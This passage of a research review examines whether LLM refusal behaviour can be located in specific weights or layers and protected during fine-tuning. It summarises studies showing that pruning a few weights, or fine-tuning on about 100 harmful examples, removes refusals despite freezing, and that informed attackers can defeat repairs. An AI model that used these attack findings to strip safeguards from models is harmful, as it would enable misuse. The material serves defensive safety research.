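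Li and colleagues tested whether methods find the same region when given different harmful prompts. They ran four published methods on ten sets of prompts, but couldn't reproduce the one that selects whole layers. For the other three, they divided the number of components that all ten regions shared by the number that appeared in any of them. The scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.72 and fell sharply after they removed components that also mattered for ordinary requests. For one method that selects individual weights in Llama-2-7B, the score fell from 0.29 to 0.18.

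Li and colleagues call this overlap low to moderate, but the measure is strict. If ten regions of equal size share 80 percent of their weights and the rest of each region is unique, the score is only 0.8/2.8, or 0.29. Their results are therefore consistent with a substantial common core, though a less stable one once the ordinary components are removed.

### Other forms of separation

Safety behaviour could be separate from other abilities without occupying a single linear subspace. CAST, for example, looks for the separation in attention heads. Ponkshe and colleagues studied only linear subspaces. They accept that changing a model's activations along one direction can switch refusal on or off, but they dispute the further claim that this reveals a stable part of the weights that carries only safety.

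A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions. When it does, the features' directions must overlap, even if their meanings are distinct. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express activations using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports that safety features become separable in this larger space and uses them to choose the directions for LoRA training. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety and general learning as overlapping in the ordinary weights, and rewrites the weights to separate the two more clearly.

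### Does this apply to honesty?

The weight-space experiments above measured safety by refusals or harmful answers, so they provide little evidence about honesty. Researchers also disagree about whether honesty is part of safety or a general ability. Sun and colleagues count truthfulness among the general abilities that safety training should preserve.

Tests on other behaviours suggest that several mechanisms are involved. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to defer to the user, such as by abandoning a correct answer under pressure. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared directions for sycophancy and truthfulness in the activations of a Gemma-3 model. The average cosine similarity between them was −0.22, and they shared about a third of their 32 most relevant attention heads. Steering along the truthfulness direction improved factual accuracy without changing sycophancy,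 while steering along the sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy with little effect on accuracy.

Reducing sycophancy doesn't reliably strengthen refusals. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested three Qwen3.5 models and found no consistent improvement when users made harmful requests directly. Random directions in the activations sometimes increased refusals as much or more. Training on sycophantic answers had weakened resistance to pressure, however, and some of the less sycophantic models recovered part of it. A direction that protects refusals may therefore not protect honesty, and these tests on activations don't establish whether either behaviour depends on separate weights.

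## Does protecting the located parameters preserve safe behaviour?

Even if researchers find the parameters that produce a model's refusals, freezing them may not preserve the refusals. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever the sum of two parameters, u and v, is greater than 0.5, and that after training u = 1 and v = 0. The refusal comes entirely from u, and setting u to zero would break it. But fine-tuning could also break it by lowering v to −1 while u stays frozen.

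We therefore need separate evidence to show that a behaviour is computed in particular parameters, that changing them would break it, and that freezing them preserves it. In the example, u alone produces the refusal, but changing either parameter can break it, so only freezing both protects it.

### Freezing the weights that refusals depend on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary abilities. They scored each weight w by |w × ∂L/∂w|, a first-order estimate of how much deleting the weight would change the loss. They then selected the weights that scored highest on refusals, excluding those that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. Deleting less than 3 percent of the smaller model's weights, selected this way,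 made nearly all harmful requests succeed. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50 percent, down from 58 percent.

Freezing weights gave much less protection. The researchers froze those with the highest refusal scores and fine-tuned the model on ordinary Alpaca examples. The table shows how often harmful requests then succeeded.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
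|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped substantially only when there were ten training examples. Even then, with two-thirds of the weights frozen, the success rate stayed above 20 percent. The training data were harmless, so refusals failed even though no one was trying to get around the frozen weights.

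The choice of score may be part of the reason, because a score that measures the effect of deleting a weight can miss weights that do nothing now but could do harm once training changes them. In the example, v is zero, so its score is zero, even though refusal is just as sensitive to v as to u.

Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on 100 harmful examples and located the parameters whose changes mattered most to safety across several languages. Copying only those changes into the original model raised its rate of harmful answers in English from 0 to 31.7 percent. They then froze those parameters, repeated the fine-tuning and located a new set. Copying the new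 set's changes into the original model instead raised the rate to 30.5 percent.

They also report that the two sets had no parameters in common, but their scoring method guarantees this. The score multiplies each parameter's change by its gradient, so a frozen parameter always scores zero. The copying experiment is better evidence because it shows that changes outside the original set can do about as much damage.

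### Restoring refusals at one depth

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whole layers instead of individual weights. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples, which removed nearly all refusals. They then ran each fine-tuned model alongside the original on the same text and, at every token, replaced one layer's output with the original model's. Replacing an early layer's output did little, but replacing a layer's output beyond a certain depth brought refusals back. On Llama-3.1-8B, that depth was about halfway through the 32 layers. Inserting the original model's output for a harmless prompt did not bring refusals back.

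Next they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused, as a range over three runs. The original models refused at least 91 percent.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Control layers frozen |
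|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| All six models | 100 | 0–6% | 0–3% | 0–7% |

With few harmful examples, freezing the located layers usually protected refusals better than freezing the control layers, so the location carried useful information. With 100 harmful examples, neither kind of freezing preserved refusals. Full fine-tuning on Llama gave the same result, so the failure wasn't specific to LoRA. Freezing the middle layers, as an earlier defence had proposed, also failed on the four models tested.

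The refusal rates overstate the failure because they count only responses that contain a standard refusal phrase. With the located layers frozen, Llama Guard classified 30 percent of responses as safe even though they contained no such phrase, up from 7 percent without freezing. Most of these responses included a legal or ethical warning. On OLMo-2-13B, freezing the located layers cut the share of unsafe responses from about 90 percent to between 23 and 63 percent, while freezing the control layers hardly changed it. On Llama, the improvement was only a few points.

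A company that offers fine-tuning is more likely to receive a mixture of ordinary and harmful data. Lee and colleagues froze the located layers and fine-tuned Llama on such mixtures. When 5 percent of the data was harmful, the model still learned its task and refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests. When 15 percent was harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 percent. Freezing may therefore preserve safe behaviour when a customer's data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but not when an attacker can add more.

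The percentages may not carry over to larger datasets, because the number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. At 5 percent, a dataset of 100 examples contains only five harmful ones. A customer's dataset of 10,000 would contain 500, five times the largest number tested.

### Where the damage went

Replacing a layer's output and freezing layers test different things. Replacing the output after training shows that the changed later layers can still produce a refusal when given the right input. Freezing layers changes the update that training produces, and the new update can put more of the damage in the later layers.

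Lee and colleagues saw this happen on Llama. With nothing frozen, refusals returned when they restored the output of layer 15. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, they had to restore layer 27 or 28 instead. Restoring a frozen layer changes nothing, so the layer they needed to restore had to be later than 17, but restoring layers 18, 21 or 24 also had almost no effect. As they froze more layers, the total weight change shrank to 0.55 times its original size, while the average change per trainable module grew to 1.57 times. Training just four layers removed most refusals on at least five of the six models.

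Another approach is to repair models after fine-tuning by removing the two strongest singular directions from each matrix's weight change. After short training runs, this restored refusal rates to between 76 and 100 percent on four models. But when Llama was trained for eight passes through the data instead of three, the repair brought it back to only 35 percent of its original refusal rate, rather than 99 percent. An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it completely.

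From these failures they derive five checks for any defence based on a location:

1. **An informed attacker.** Test the defence against someone who knows how it works.
2. **A working range.** Report how much harmful data the defence can withstand and where it fails.
3. **Harmless requests.** One repair restored refusals of harmful requests to 98 percent but made the model refuse 66 percent of harmless ones.
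4. **A matched control.** Against informed attackers, projecting the weight change onto an alignment subspace did no better than shrinking the whole change by a matching amount.
5. **A warning sign.** The defender needs something measurable that signals failure. A detector based on the singular values of the weight change caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

### Training only the least sensitive weights

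Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, report a much better result from freezing. Their score for each weight is

ESI = |σ × ∂S/∂w|

where S is the average probability, according to a separate judge model, that the answer to a harmful request is safe. The factor σ, a standard deviation taken from the trained model, estimates how much the weight is likely to vary. Unlike Wei and colleagues' score, ESI can flag a weight whose current value is zero.

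The score is good at finding weights that refusals depend on. Adding random noise to the top-scoring 1 percent of weights in Llama-3-8B raised the success rate of harmful requests from 15.3 to 59.1 percent. Adding noise to a random 1 percent raised it only to 15.6 percent, and adding noise to the weights picked by the best of four older scores raised it to 37.6 percent.

To protect safe behaviour, Qi and colleagues train only the 10 percent of weights with the lowest scores and freeze the rest. Like CAST, which works with attention heads, the method depends on finding parts of the network that are safe to change. They fine-tuned three models on news classification, medical questions and school mathematics for about 1,000 steps each. The table shows the range of percentage-point increases in the success rate of harmful requests. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised to get past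 refusals.

| Weights trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 8.8–11.4 | 15.3–17.8 |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 0.1–1.1 | 1.7–2.0 |

The main claim is that the method keeps the loss of safety within 1 percent. The HarmBench result roughly fits this, but the increase on WildJailbreak was about twice as large. The comparison with randomly chosen weights is still strong evidence that the choice of weights matters, since both versions trained the same number of weights and learned the tasks about equally well.

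The result doesn't contradict the earlier failures, because the test conditions were so different:

| | Wei and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10–100 ordinary instructions | 5–100 harmful examples, some runs mixed with ordinary data | 2,000–4,000 ordinary task examples |
| What they froze | Up to 67% of weights | Layers up to the recovery depth | 90% of weights |
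| A harmful request succeeds if | The answer has no refusal phrase | The answer has no refusal phrase | The answer complies fully |

Qi and colleagues also had less damage to prevent. Even their random control raised the attack success rate by less than 18 points, whereas 100 Alpaca examples raised it to 94 percent in Wei and colleagues' test. They also score the model more leniently, because they don't count a partly harmful answer as a successful attack. The method passes the check for a matched control, but its developers tested it only on ordinary data. It is still unknown whether refusals would survive if an attacker trained the same tenth of the weights on harmful examples.

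These experiments froze 90 percent of the model. They support the claim that some weights are relatively safe to train, but they don't show that protecting only a small safety region, such as the top 1 percent of weights, would preserve refusals.

### Constraining the final hidden state

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures to redundancy in the parameters. A large model has so many ways to produce the same output that blocking some of them leaves others open. In one test, they trained a model on harmful data while limiting how far its weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful responses rose from 8 to 73 percent, although the distance from the original weights barely changed.

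In another test, they confined each weight matrix's update to a randomly chosen subspace, and harmful training still succeeded every time. They conclude that harmful directions exist throughout the parameter space. But the test fixed only the input direction of each update and left the output direction free. All the runs could therefore have used the same few harmful output directions, so the result doesn't show that such directions are everywhere.

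Their defence, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), constrains the final hidden state, the vector from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. Before fine-tuning, they record this vector at the end of a few harmful prompts, called anchors. During fine-tuning they minimise

L_task + λ × average ‖h − h_original‖²

where h is the current vector for an anchor and λ is 50. The weights can all change, as long as the vectors for the anchors stay close to the originals.

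They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes through datasets in which 10 percent of the examples were harmful. The table gives averages over four tasks.

| Method | What it constrains | Harmful responses | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | Drift in internal representations | 62.5% | 73.3 |
| Booster | Harmful gradient directions | 62.3% | 73.7 |
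| Lisa | Distance the weights move | 52.5% | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | Probabilities of output tokens | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| SBR | Final hidden states | 5.7% | 78.2 |

The same constraint left 76.8 percent of responses harmful when applied at layer 2, 55.9 percent at layer 30, and only 5.8 percent at layer 32, the last layer. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that later layers can undo the benefit of protecting earlier ones.

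These results don't show that all gradient-based defences must fail. SafeGrad computes a fresh safety gradient at every step and projects the user's gradient off it, which none of the baselines does. SBR also works through gradients, since it adds a safety loss with a fixed weight. Like SafeGrad's KL loss, this loss pulls the model back once it drifts. Both methods keep measuring the model's behaviour on harmful prompts, whereas a fixed mask only keeps certain weights from changing.

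SBR's loss also directly constrains only the vector at the end of a prompt. That vector determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer, but later tokens depend on later vectors. The defence might therefore be weaker if an attacker supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SBR doesn't directly address jailbreaks used after training.

A single anchor was nearly as effective as eight. The paper explains this by showing that the model's final vectors for different harmful prompts lie close together, so holding one in place also limits how far nearby vectors move. However, as in SafeGrad's tests, all the harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, and the vector for a less familiar kind of request might lie further from the anchor.

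### Choosing the location during training

Another option is to decide in advance where a network will learn something. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by choosing which parts of the gradient to block for each training example. Suppose a model has two parameters, the second reserved for virology. If a virology text has the gradient (2, 3), the update uses only (0, 3). Deleting the second parameter after training should then remove much of what the model learned about virology.

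Leaving virology texts out of training is easier than gradient routing but requires finding all of them. With gradient routing, labelled texts first build useful features in the reserved part of the network. The model then also uses those features on similar unlabelled texts, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, routing removed a chosen topic better than data filtering whenever some of the relevant stories lacked labels, but the model performed worse on the other stories.

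They also trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed just 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved part at first raised the loss more on ordinary text than on virology text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two virology documents, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on virology and 0.032 above it on ordinary text, so the separation between the two was real but very incomplete.

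Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Gradient routing blocks gradients at chosen activations, which also disturbs the gradients of earlier layers and still lets some protected weights change. The newer method calculates the full gradient and then sets the unwanted parameter entries to zero. It treats three kinds of training examples differently:

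| Examples | Parts of the network used | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, their method removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their method needed about 6 percent more computation to learn the other subjects equally well.

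The removal was also harder to reverse than ordinary unlearning. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to its baseline loss, the same number as with strict filtering. After RMU, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal representations of a subject, the number was 13 million. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters and several removable modules, and reports that isolation improves with scale.

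These methods locate knowledge so that developers can delete it, whereas protecting refusals means keeping a behaviour working while the rest of the network changes. Even if training confined refusals to one module, later fine-tuning could change other layers so that the module's output no longer affected the model's responses. Deleting dangerous knowledge protects in a different way, because less of it can then be extracted if the model loses its refusals.

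In one toy experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid to reach two kinds of squares, one wanted and one unwanted, and routed each behaviour to a separate module. With only 5 percent of squares labelled, using just the module for the wanted behaviour worked about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. They did not test whether that behaviour would survive further training.
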